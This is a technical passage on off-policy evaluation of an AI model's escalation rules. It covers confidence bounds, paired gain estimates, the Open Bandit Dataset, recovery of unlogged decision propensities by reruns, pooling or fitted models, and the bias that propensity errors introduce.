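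These intervals assume that the average is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable when hundreds of cases share the weight. But suppose the old assistant had escalated low-risk requests with probability 0.0005 instead of 0.05. The log would contain about four such cases, each with a weight of 2,000, and there is about an 80% chance that all four would be successes. The self-normalised estimate for B would then be 0.94, with a calculated standard error of 0.024. The real uncertainty from those four cases is about 0.087, but it can't be calculated from the log because none of the four failed. The bootstrap, one of the alternatives that *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) lists, would not help, because it recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the log, and every resample would draw on the same four successes.

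Finite-sample bounds avoid the normal approximation. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the true value above

estimate − b × √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where b is the largest possible weighted outcome, 2 for A and 20 for B. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance as well, and so depends less on b. The old policy's observed value is 0.832, and the 95% lower bounds from the plain estimates are:

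| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.851 | 0.837 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.843 | 0.779 |
| Hoeffding | 0.836 | 0.655 |

The guarantee costs A little, and its lower bound stays above 0.832 throughout. B's does not.

The estimate can be far less certain when weights multiply over many steps. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) computed lower bounds from 100,000 episodes of a simulated driving task. The average weighted outcome was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's bound was −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703, for a quantity that cannot be negative. Their own method gave a bound of 0.154. It clips weighted outcomes at an upper limit, which can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on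 the true one. They choose the limit using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. Even so, in a simulation of online advertising, they needed 2 million episodes to show that a new policy with an expected outcome of 0.086 was better than an old one with 0.0765.

More recent bounds adapt to the weights that actually occur. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives intervals that depend on the observed variance and don't require the analyst to know the largest possible weight. The paper's example is a trial in which most weights are at most 5 but a small high-risk group could produce weights of 1,000. These intervals, like those of Karampatziakis and colleagues, also remain valid however often the developer looks at the results. An ordinary interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so a developer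 who finds it inconclusive, collects another week of logs and recalculates no longer has 95% confidence.

A candidate like B is still hard to evaluate. Kuzborskij and colleagues tested several lower bounds on simulated logs of 10,000 cases with an effective sample size of 655, close to B's. Over 100 repetitions, every finite-sample bound stayed below the true value, but none came close to it. A bound based on empirical likelihood, which relies on large samples, was very close to the true value on average but exceeded it more often than it should have. Their own bound was the tightest of the finite-sample ones at high confidence, but its proof assumes that only one decision can succeed in each context. That assumption is false here because the assistant and a human could each resolve many of the same requests.

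### Estimating the gain as a paired difference

What the developer usually wants to know is whether the candidate beats the old policy. Computing two separate intervals and checking whether they overlap wastes information, because both values come from the same requests. If October happened to bring unusually easy requests, both estimates will be too high, and much of the error will cancel in the difference. The developer should therefore calculate a difference for each request and average those:

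estimated gain = (1/n) × Σ (wᵢ − 1) × yᵢ

The 1 in wᵢ − 1 is the old policy's own weight, which is always 1. For A the gain is 0.028 with a standard error of 0.0039. Treating the two values as independent would give a standard error of 0.0066. The outcomes of the 7,600 low-risk requests that the old assistant answered hardly affect the difference, because wᵢ − 1 is only about 0.05 for those requests.

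With a quarter as much data, the choice between separate and paired intervals could change the conclusion. The separate intervals would be 0.839 to 0.881 for A and 0.817 to 0.847 for the old policy, which overlap. The paired interval for the gain would be 0.013 to 0.043, which excludes zero.

Pairing works well with self-normalising. The developer subtracts the old policy's average from the self-normalised estimate, and computes the standard error from the per-request differences wᵢ(yᵢ − V) − (yᵢ − ȳ), where ȳ is the old average and the weights have been rescaled to average 1. For A this reduces the standard error to 0.0027. Pairing reduces the standard error less for B, which seldom agrees with the old policy. B's gain is 0.068, plus or minus 0.075 with plain weights and 0.018 with self-normalised ones, so only the self-normalised interval excludes zero.

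### A public log with everything recorded

The Open Bandit Dataset lets anyone try these methods on real decisions. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released it in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, along with software for the main estimators. It contains more than 26 million records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. Each record includes features of the user, the item shown, its position on the page, whether the user clicked, and the probability that the system would show that item there.

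The site ran two policies side by side for a week in November 2019. One chose items uniformly at random. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item and favours the items with the highest draws. Having both lets researchers estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and check it against the clicks that the policy actually received. In the campaign covering all items, the random policy's rate was 3.5 clicks per thousand recommendations. The typical errors in estimating it from the Thompson sampling log, also in clicks per thousand, were:

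| Estimate | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IPW | 1.90 | 0.49 |
| Self-normalised | 1.64 | 0.51 |
| Outcome model | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Doubly robust | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust, large weights reduced | 0.77 | 0.32 |

With 10,000 records, the plain estimate's typical error was more than half the quantity it was estimating. The outcome model was much more accurate at that size but did not improve with thirty times as much data, as one would expect if most of its error was bias. In the two smaller campaigns, for men's and women's items, the most accurate method was the outcome model at 10,000 records and the doubly robust estimate with reduced weights at 300,000. A developer with a small log therefore has reason to compute both estimates and to worry if the difference between them is large.

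The data set covers only two policies, and its analysis assumes that a click on one item doesn't depend on the other items shown beside it. Saito and colleagues calculated the propensities by simulating the Thompson sampling policy many times with the settings it had used on the site. They could do this because the company had kept those settings.

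## Recovering probabilities that the logs did not record

The developer of an assistant seldom has a log as complete as the fashion website's. More often, the log contains conversations and a few settings but no probabilities for the decisions. The developer can recover the probabilities in four ways: read them from the configuration of an experiment or rollout, run the old system again, pool several old versions, or fit a model to the old decisions. Which ones will work depends on what the log contains and why the old decisions varied.

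### What deployment logs hold

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its *Gen AI* lists the standard fields for applications built on language models. It has fields for the messages, the model, the temperature, the random seed, the reason the model stopped and the scores from any later evaluation, but none for the probability of a token or a decision.

The log may lack even the conversation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every record to name the provider and the type of operation, but makes messages and system instructions opt-in because they are sensitive. Without them, an analyst cannot work out what the candidate would have done, let alone how likely the old decision was. A log can also lack context that the provider stores. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a feature, in beta since November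 2026, that keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers so that each request sends only the new messages. A developer who logs only the requests records just part of each context, and the stored copy disappears within an hour of its last use.

Model providers return little that would help recover these probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the interface includes token probabilities only if the developer requests them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove that option, along with the temperature setting, whenever the model reasons before it answers. Two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, always reason first. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes a field that marks a response as a refusal and names the policy category behind it. This labels the decision clearly, but the example response has no field for the refusal's probability.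 Anthropic also lets developers retry a refused request on another Claude model. If an application does this, the log needs to record both steps, because a user who got an answer from the second model never experienced the refusal.

Record-keeping law is unlikely to supply the missing probabilities. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor operation, but it does not require them to record the probability of each decision.

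### Where the randomness came from

A propensity can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if something besides the context affected the old decision. An experiment is the best case, because the developer chose the probabilities. A staged rollout, which gives a new version to a growing share of users, works similarly if software picks the users at random. Human reviewers also add variation, since two reviewers may treat the same request differently and the shift schedule may determine which one gets it.

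Language models also sample tokens randomly. The temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up, but developers are losing access to it. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and can do the same on Claude Haiku 5.5. These models still sample randomly, at whatever temperature the provider has set.

Sampling alone can change whether a model refuses a prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. Some of this variation comes from partial answers. The average share across models was 25% with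 three labels, 18% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11% when they counted as refusals.

A deployed system normally runs at a single temperature. Across the five seeds, 13% to 24% of prompts changed label at temperature 1.0 and 5% to 12% at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. However, five runs will miss most small propensities. If a model complies 2% of the time, only about one in ten sets of five runs will show both decisions.

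The variation also differed greatly by topic. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. This pattern can make a safety rule harder to test, because the requests the rule is meant for may be the ones where sampling from the old model produces the least variation. Larsen's models are small by current standards, so developers should measure their own system before relying on these rates.

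### Reading the configuration

If an experiment randomised the decision, the propensity is in the experiment's settings. For example, a developer who had the assistant decide every high-risk request by a fair coin toss can enter 0.50 in the missing column for those requests.

Rollouts usually randomise something one step removed, the version of the system. Suppose 80% of users had version 1, which escalated 40% of high-risk requests, and 20% had version 2, which escalated 90%. The overall propensity of escalation is then

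0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.50

The configuration gives the shares, 0.80 and 0.20. These change during a rollout, so the developer needs the dated history of the settings as well as their final values. If the versions themselves made random choices, the developer has to recover the 0.40 and the 0.90 by one of the other methods.

Configured probabilities can differ from the actual ones. For example, an engineer may have exempted large customers from version 2, or the system may have fallen back to version 1 whenever version 2 timed out. A simple check is to compare the configured share with the logged one. If the assistant tossed a fair coin to decide whether to escalate each of 2,000 high-risk requests, the number escalated should fall between 956 and 1,044 in 95% of logs. A count of 1,100 would indicate that something besides the coin toss affected which requests were escalated.

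Many rollouts randomize by user rather than by request, so that a person does not get a different assistant every few minutes. The propensities are still correct, but all of a user's requests depend on one random draw. The standard errors given earlier will be too small because they treat requests as independent. Resampling whole users in a bootstrap fixes this.

### Running the old system again

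If the old system still exists, the developer can estimate the probability of each logged decision by giving the system the same context many times and counting how often it makes that decision. The developer needs the full context, the same model and instructions, the same safety filters and the same results from any tools, but does not need to explain why the system behaved as it did.

Counting works badly for rare decisions. If the true propensity is 0.02, 50 runs will produce no instance of the decision in 36% of contexts (0.98 to the power of 50), and an estimated propensity of zero gives an infinite weight. In the running example, the old assistant escalated 400 low-risk requests with a propensity of 0.05. After 50 runs of each, about 31 would have a count of zero. Adding the logged decision to the count avoids zeros but makes the weights too small on average. With a true propensity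 of 0.02, the average weight would be 32 when it should be 50.

A better method is to rerun the old rule on the same input until it makes the logged decision again, and count the runs. If that decision has propensity p, the expected count is exactly 1/p. The developer can use the count as the weight for a candidate rule that always makes that decision, or multiply it by the candidate's probability of making that decision if the candidate is random. The resulting estimate is unbiased.

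It also takes surprisingly few runs. Candidate B, which escalates everything, needs weights only for the 1,400 escalated requests. On average, the 400 low-risk requests take 20 runs each and the 1,000 high-risk ones take two, for a total of 10,000 runs. Running each of the 1,400 requests fifty times instead would take 70,000. If overlap holds, the expected total for any candidate that always makes the same decision in the same context equals the number of requests in the log, because decisions that take more runs to recur also appear less often in the log.

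The number of runs is a noisy estimate of the weight. Its standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, which is nearly as large as the mean when p is small, so a request whose weight should be 20 could easily get 3 or 50. Over the whole log, this noise raises the standard error of B's plain estimate from 0.038 to 0.054, about the same effect as discarding half the data. For candidate A, the standard error rises from 0.0055 to 0.0069. Repeating the procedure five times and averaging the run counts lowers B's standard error to 0.042, but takes 50,000 runs.

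If the old assistant escalated a request and the re-run version answers it a thousand times in a row, either the original decision was a rare accident or something has changed. Stopping the re-runs at a fixed limit biases the weights downward, so the developer should report how many requests reached the limit.

Small labeling errors can greatly change the weight of a rare decision. Larsen found that the labeling model gave different labels to 0.4% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of such pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. If a labeling model mistakes 3% of answers for refusals and 3% of refusals for answers, an assistant that refuses 2% of the time will appear to refuse 4.9% of the time, and the weight of a refusal will fall from 50 to about 20. An assistant that records its decision as a field, such as "escalate", avoids this problem.

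Old systems don't stay available for long. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its interface on 30 November, which gave developers whose logs came from that model two months to run it again. No one can repeat the human reviews under the original conditions either, because the reviewers would remember some cases and treat a test differently from live work.

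### Why recomputed token probabilities can be wrong

When the decision is a single token, someone who hosts an open model can skip the repeated runs and compute the token's probability directly. For example, if a small routing model writes either "answer" or "escalate", the probability of the logged token is the propensity. For a refusal written out in full, the token probabilities give only the probability of that exact wording, but the propensity is the total probability of every text that counts as a refusal.

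Even for a single text, the recomputed probability can differ from its value when the system was live. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server is processing together. Larsen ran each prompt five times at temperature 0, which should give the same text every time. All five responses were identical for only 73% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 18% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen thinks rounding during batched processing is the likely cause.

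Such small errors hardly matter for a one-token decision, but they compound over a whole response, as they did for the clone of the logging policy described earlier. If the probability of every token is off by 1% in the same direction, the probability of a 200-token response is off by a factor of 7.3. Independent errors of that size would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 14%.

Recomputing probabilities with settings that differ from the live system's causes larger errors than rounding does. Suppose the routing model's raw probabilities are 0.30 for "escalate" and 0.70 for "answer", and the live system sampled at a temperature of 0.5. That temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the chance of escalation was 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.16. An analyst who used the raw 0.30 would give an escalated request a weight of 3.3 instead of 6.4. Some systems also discard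 unlikely tokens before sampling, which turns small probabilities into zeros. Changing the system instruction or the way the stored text is split into tokens will also change the probabilities.

Propensities are also easy to get wrong when a model reasons before answering. Suppose that half of a model's possible lines of reasoning on some request lead to a refusal and half to an answer, and that the reasoning always determines which one the model gives. The propensity of refusing is 0.50. But an analyst who recomputes the probability of a logged refusal with the logged reasoning included in the input will get a value close to 1. The developer therefore has to estimate the propensity by running the model on the request repeatedly and having it generate new reasoning each time.

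### Pooling successive versions

Many old systems made no random choices on any given day, but Strehl and colleagues showed that logs from such systems can still be usable if the rule changed over time. If a system always chose one ad on the first day and another on the second, with equal traffic on both days, an analyst can treat the two days as one policy that chose each ad with probability 0.5. More generally, the pooled propensity of a decision is its average probability across all the rounds in the log. Strehl and colleagues proved that the weighted estimate has the same expected value as it would if this single random policy had made all the decisions.

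In the running example, suppose the old assistant never chose at random between answering and escalating high-risk requests. Version 1 answered all 1,000 that arrived in the first half of October, and version 2 escalated all 1,000 in the second half. The pooled propensity is 0.50, so every escalated high-risk request gets a weight of 2, and the estimate for candidate A is still 0.86.

The randomness now comes from when each request arrived, so the proof requires that the traffic not drift. Suppose high-risk requests became harder in the second half of the month, and human reviewers would have resolved 70% of the earlier ones but resolved 60% of the later ones. A's true value over the month is 0.85, but the pooled estimate is 0.84 because all the logged escalations come from the harder half. The developer can look for drift by comparing requests that both versions handled in the same way.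 If the success rate for answered low-risk requests and the share of high-risk requests were the same in both halves, pooling is more believable, though neither check would reveal a change confined to the high-risk group. Pooling is also safer when the versions alternated daily than when one replaced the other once.

Strehl and colleagues also assume that the choice of versions did not depend on the data used in the evaluation. Teams often violate this assumption. If a week of complaints that was bad by chance leads a team to switch to version 2, that week will count against version 1 in the log, and version 2 will look better than it is. Strehl and colleagues describe evaluating a policy on the same data that shaped it as an important open problem.

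### Combining logs from several random policies

Successive versions are often random themselves, with known or recoverable probabilities. The developer then has a choice of denominator for each weight. Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe three options. Naive weighting divides by the probability under the version that actually made the decision. Balanced weighting divides by the average probability across versions, with each version counted in proportion to its number of cases:

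p̄(a | x) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × pₖ(a | x)

where pₖ is version k's probability of decision a in context x, and nₖ is the number of cases it logged. This is the pooled propensity of Strehl and colleagues, with the probabilities of each version written out. Weighted IPS makes a separate estimate from each version's log and then averages the estimates, giving the less noisy ones more influence.

Suppose version 1 escalated high-risk requests with probability 0.10 and version 2 with probability 0.90, and each handled 1,000 of them. Together they escalated 1,000, the same number as in the running log. The developer wants to know what fraction of the 2,000 would succeed if humans handled them all. Naive weighting gives each of version 1's 100 escalated requests a weight of 10 and each of version 2's 900 a weight of 1.11. Balanced weighting gives all 1,000 a weight of 2. The table shows the standard error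 of each estimate when 70% of escalations succeed throughout the month. It also shows the expected value of each estimate when the success rate falls from 70% to 60% in version 2's half of the month, which makes the true average 0.65.

| Weighting | Standard error without drift | Estimate with drift (truth 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.041 | 0.65 |
| Balanced | 0.017 | 0.61 |
| Weighted | 0.017 | 0.60 |

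Huh and Seo cite 2017 work by Agarwal and colleagues in which the balanced and weighted estimates were each best on some problems and the naive estimate was never best. That ranking assumes that every version saw the same kind of traffic. When traffic drifts, naive weighting has an advantage because it estimates the candidate's value correctly on each version's own requests and then averages over all of them, while the other two give more weight to whichever period has more of the relevant decisions. A developer with enough data should compute both the naive and balanced estimates and treat a large gap between them as a sign of drift.

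Naive weighting requires each version to have had some chance of making the candidate's decisions. Balanced weighting requires this of only one version, so it can handle the October example, in which neither version was random.

Huh and Seo's estimator adds a correction to the balanced estimate. The correction averages zero and uses only the logging probabilities, so it needs no model of the outcome. In their benchmark tests, the estimator was generally more accurate than existing ways of weighting several logs. It relies on the same assumption of stable traffic.

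### Fitting a model to the old decisions

If neither the old system nor its configuration survives, the developer can train a model to predict the old decision from the context and use its predicted probabilities as propensities. This is often the only option when human reviewers made the old decisions. Strehl and colleagues estimated the probabilities by regression and set a minimum for them, so that a prediction close to zero could not produce an enormous weight.

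In the running example, the context is only a risk label, so the developer can fit a model by counting how often the old assistant escalated each kind of request. When the context is a whole conversation, the developer has to choose the model's inputs and the type of model, and these choices affect both the accuracy and the precision of the estimate.

The inputs should include everything that influenced the old decision and nothing that happened after it. Omitting an influence that also affects the outcome creates a hidden confounder. Including later information is just as harmful and easier to do by accident. If the inputs include the time a request took to resolve, for example, and only humans take longer than a minute, the model will predict every decision almost perfectly. All the fitted propensities will then be close to 1, and weighting will change nothing. Candidate A's self-normalised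 estimate would be 0.877, the same misleading average as before weighting. Near-perfect accuracy in predicting the old decisions is therefore suspicious unless the old system followed a fixed rule.

Analysts usually check a fitted model's calibration, which means grouping cases by predicted probability and comparing each group's average prediction with how often the decision occurred. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. The old assistant escalated 14% of all requests, so a model that predicts 0.14 for every request is perfectly calibrated. With this model, the estimate for candidate B is 0.771, the raw success rate of escalated requests, instead of 0.90. Checking the average weight would not reveal the error either, because that average is exactly 1. The developer would notice the error only by checking calibration separately for low-risk and high-risk requests.

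Ozolcer and Bae estimated the unrecorded probabilities for their health-coaching assistant. Their pilot covered 23 sessions and 350 conversation turns. They split each decision into the choice of tool (web search, running code, email or none) and the style of the reply (concise or detailed). They fitted a cross-fitted classifier for each part, using features of the conversation and the user, and multiplied the two estimated probabilities to get the propensity of the whole decision.

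The calibration error, a weighted average of the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. An error of 0.157 is large for this purpose. The assistant used a tool on 26% of late turns, and if the classifier had underestimated that probability by 0.157, a weight of 3.8 would have become 9.7. The pilot's weights were capped at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached the cap. However, the cap would not correct a weight of 9.7 that should be 3.8.

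Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that, in a given context, the choice of tool and the style of the reply are independent. If the assistant used a tool half the time, and wrote detailed replies on those turns and no others, the true probability of a detailed reply with a tool would be 0.50, but the product would be 0.25 and the weight twice what it should be. A single classifier for all the combinations would avoid the assumption, but it would have to estimate eight probabilities together instead of four for the tool and two for the style. The pilot had little data for estimating all eight, since the assistant used the email tool on only seven turns.

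## How errors in the recovered probabilities distort the estimate

Some of the recovered propensities will be wrong, whatever method the developer uses. How much an error distorts the estimate depends on the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one, so an error of two percentage points can be harmless for a request with a large propensity but ruin the estimate when the propensity is small.

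### The bias of a weighted estimate

Let p̂(a | x) be the estimated probability that the old policy makes decision a in context x, and p(a | x) the true one. The expected weighted outcome of a request with context x is now

Σₐ p(a | x) × [π(a | x) / p̂(a | x)] × m(x, a)

where π is the candidate's probability and m the average outcome, as before. The first factor is what the old policy really did, and the denominator is what the developer thinks it did. They no longer cancel, so the expression multiplies each outcome by p/p̂. Subtracting the true policy value gives the formula that Dudík and colleagues derive:

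bias of plain IPW = average of (p/p̂ − 1) × m

The average is over all contexts, with decisions made as the candidate would make them.

Suppose the developer thinks the old assistant escalated high-risk requests with probability 0.40, when the true figure is 0.50. Candidate A escalates all of these requests, which make up 20% of the total and succeed 70% of the time when escalated. The bias is 0.2 × (0.50/0.40 − 1) × 0.70 = 0.035, so the estimate for A rises from 0.86 to 0.895. A's apparent gain over the old policy rises from 280 to 630 requests per 10,000.

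Self-normalising removes any error that all the weights share. In a large log, its bias is

[average of (p/p̂ − 1) × (m − V)] / [average of p/p̂]

where V is the candidate's true value. Overweighting a group now matters only if the group's success rate differs from the average. High-risk escalations succeed less often than A's requests as a whole, so overweighting them lowers the estimate, to 0.852. One wrong propensity therefore makes A look better than it is under one formula and worse under the other.

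The term p/p̂ − 1 is the same as (p − p̂)/p̂, so an error of a given size does most harm when the propensity is small:

| True propensity | Estimated propensity | Correct weight | Weight used | Error in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 67% |

The estimate for candidate B, which escalates everything, depends on the last row. If the developer takes the propensity of escalating a low-risk request to be 0.03 instead of 0.05, B's plain estimate becomes 1.41, a success rate of 141%. An equal error in the other direction, to 0.07, gives 0.68. If both errors were equally likely, the estimate would average 1.04 instead of 0.90, so even errors that average zero can bias the result upward. With 0.03, the self-normalised estimate is 0.917, much closer to the truth, because nearly all of B's weight is on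 low-risk requests.

### A bound on the bias

Strehl and colleagues, who replaced any estimated propensity below a threshold τ with τ, proved a limit on the bias that results from errors in the rest:

|bias| ≤ √(average squared propensity error) / τ

The squared error for each context is the largest squared error among its decisions. The bound applies when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the candidate never chooses at random, and the true propensity of its decision is at least τ in every context. For candidate B with the 0.03 error and a threshold of 0.03, the bound is 0.60 and the actual bias is 0.51.

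The division by τ is unavoidable, as an example from Strehl and colleagues shows. In a single context where every outcome is 1, the estimated propensity is τ and the true one is τ + ε, the estimate is too high by ε/τ. If the true propensity is below τ, the thresholded estimate can be far too low for that context but never too high on average. A developer who wants to avoid overstating a candidate's value may find this error useful.

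The developer can't calculate the bound from the log, because it requires the true propensities, but can use it to work out how accurate the recovered propensities need to be. To guarantee a bias below 0.01 with a threshold of 0.05, their root mean squared error must be below 0.0005. The better of Ozolcer and Bae's two classifiers had a calibration error of 0.050, a hundred times as large, though the two measures are not quite the same. The bound is pessimistic, since it allows every error to push the estimate in the same direction.

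### How an outcome model reduces the bias

The doubly robust estimate adds weighted residuals to the predictions of an outcome model q. With estimated propensities, its expected value in context x is

Σₐ π × q + Σₐ p × (π/p̂) × (m − q)

Subtracting the true value, Σₐ π × m, and collecting terms gives

bias of doubly robust estimate = average of (1 − p/p̂) × (q − m)

This bias is a product of two errors, the relative error in the weight and the error in the predicted outcome, so it is zero if either error is zero everywhere. Dudík and colleagues also show that the bias is at most the largest relative error in the weights times the average absolute error of the outcome model. For example, if the weights are within 10% of the truth and the predictions are off by five percentage points on average, the bias is at most half a percentage point.

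Even the poor outcome model from earlier, which ignores the risk label, reduces the error. When the recovered probability is 0.03 instead of the true 0.05, B's doubly robust estimate is 0.995, which is still ten points too high, compared with 1.41 for plain weighting. A better model that predicts 0.93 for low-risk escalations, where the true value is 0.95, reduces the bias to about one point.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared exact and estimated propensities on simulated logs of a task where a fixed number of cases are chosen for treatment. Plain weighting had a relative bias above 10% in 6.3% of settings with exact propensities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones, depending on the propensity model. A better propensity model did not always give a better estimate. The typical error of the doubly robust estimate hardly changed, from 0.037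 with exact propensities to between 0.036 and 0.042 with estimated ones. The benchmark set a minimum propensity of 0.02, so no weight could exceed 50. Without such a limit, the product of the errors in the propensity and outcome models can be very large.

### Two plausible models that fail together

The best-known demonstration is a simulation in *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007), where the task is to estimate the average of an outcome that is missing for half the cases. A developer faces the same problem when estimating the value of a candidate rule that always escalates, because the log doesn't show the result of escalation for any request that the old system answered.

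In the simulation, four hidden variables determine both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The true average outcome is 210, but the observed cases average 200 and the missing ones 220. The analyst sees only four distorted versions of the hidden variables, and fits a linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for the propensity. Both models are wrong, but the errors are hard to detect. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance and its residuals showed no obvious problem. A standard check of the propensity model gave little reason to change it. Each model's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct ones.

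Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of each size and reported these root mean squared errors:

| Estimate | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised, correct propensity model | 3.86 | 1.81 |
| Self-normalised, wrong propensity model | 8.35 | 12.10 |
| Outcome model alone, wrong | 3.26 | 1.72 |
| Doubly robust, only the propensity model wrong | 2.48 | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model wrong | 3.28 | 1.75 |
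| Doubly robust, both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 |

More data made the wrongly weighted estimates worse. The bias of the self-normalised estimate grew from 1.58 to 5.05, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a case to which the wrong model gives a tiny propensity. With 1,000 cases and both models wrong, half the doubly robust estimates were within 5.32 of the truth. A few extreme samples produced the figure of 157, but most had much smaller errors. An analyst with a single log cannot know in advance whether theirs is an extreme sample, but can at least look at the weights.

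In *Comment*, one of several replies published with the article in *Statistical Science*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) blamed the design's extreme weights. When they repeated the simulation, two of the 1,000 larger samples accounted for most of the variance of the doubly robust estimate, which fell from about 6,850 to 890 without them. In one of those two samples, a case whose correct weight was about 39 received a weight of 17,068, and the estimate was −2,213. They also warned that 1,000 repetitions are too few to measure the error of such an erratic estimate. Their own run supports this, since its root mean squared error was 84, compared with Kang and Schafer's 157.

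Robins and colleagues recommended "bounded" estimators, whose estimates always stay within the possible range of the outcome. One adjusts the propensities until the doubly robust estimate reduces to a self-normalised average of observed outcomes. Another uses the weights to fit the outcome model, then averages the model's predictions. If the outcome is yes or no, a logistic outcome model keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. With 1,000 cases and both the propensity and outcome models wrong, three bounded estimators had errors of 2.8 to 3.8, compared with 1.7 for the outcome model alone.

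They argued that the outcome model's success was due to luck or "cherry-picking" in the design. To show this, they kept the same simulated population but hid the outcomes that had been visible and revealed the others. The outcome model's error rose to 5.2, while the doubly robust estimates all had lower errors, from 3.0 to 3.4. Plain weighting had the lowest error, 2.5, even though its propensity model was still wrong.

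Kang and Schafer denied the charge in their *Rejoinder* (2007). They had modelled the example on a real study of dieting among adolescents and had expected to show the benefits of combining two models. They added that the analyst could have noticed the outcome model's failure in the reversed simulation by plotting its residuals against the estimated propensities. Adding a flexible function of the propensity to the outcome model reduced its error to 2.8.

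The two sides disagree more about the remedy than the cause. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in another *Comment*, also report that a few small estimated propensities can ruin weighted and doubly robust estimates. They suggest a hybrid that uses the outcome model alone for cases whose estimated propensity is below a small threshold and the doubly robust formula for the rest. Kang and Schafer liked the idea. The hybrid avoids the enormous weights, but its estimate for the low-propensity cases is only as good as the outcome model, which was fitted with few cases like them.

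The simulation is a good reason for an assistant's developer to use a bounded estimator and set a minimum propensity. It is weaker evidence about which method is generally most accurate, because reversing the roles of the visible and hidden cases changed the methods' ranking.

### Errors that multiply over a conversation

Propensity errors multiply over the turns of a conversation, as they do over the tokens of a response. Using a propensity of 0.44 in place of the true 0.50 at each of 15 turns makes the weight almost seven times too large.

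Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured how errors in the estimated probabilities affect the value estimate in a simulated navigation task. An agent took 15 steps on a map, moving in one of four directions or staying put at each step. They estimated the old policy's probabilities from similar logged cases and varied the quality of those estimates. An average error of only 0.06 in the probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50% from the result of the same self-normalised method with the true probabilities.

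They also tried the method on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, where doctors chose doses of two drugs. They compared a neural network with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a doctor's decision from the treatment of similar patients. The nearest-neighbour propensities were closer to the benchmark, especially for the sickest patients. The benchmark favours that model because it also came from nearest neighbours, in held-out data. However, the nearest-neighbour model also gave better value estimates, with mean squared errors of 2.48 against the neural network's 4.04 on one split of the data and 2.04 against 4.65 on another. With the doubly robust method, the choice of propensity model made almost no difference, because the outcome model dominated the result. On the second split, both versions had an error of 3.90, worse than weighting with the nearest-neighbour model.

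*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) suggests aiming for accuracy in the logarithm of the propensity, because errors in the logarithm add up over the steps. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a classifier, approximately controls the square of those errors. Estimating a propensity of 0.05 as 0.03 gives the same squared error as estimating 0.50 as 0.48, but the error in the logarithm is about twelve times as large. A developer choosing between propensity models should therefore compare their log-likelihoods on held-out requests.

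### Checks on the weights and what they miss

Several checks can reveal bad weights even when the true propensities are unknown. The table applies some of them to three errors in the running example. The third error comes from the propensity model in the previous section that predicts a 0.14 chance of escalation for every request.

| | A, 0.40 used for 0.50 | B, 0.03 used for 0.05 | B, 0.14 used for every request |
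|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Plain estimate | 0.895 | 1.407 | 0.771 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 0.852 | 0.917 | 0.771 |
| Average weight (should be 1) | 1.05 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| High-risk share after weighting (should be 20%) | 24% | 13% | 71% |
| Effective sample size | 7,500 | 520 | 1,400 |
| Effective sample size with correct weights | 8,050 | 610 | 610 |

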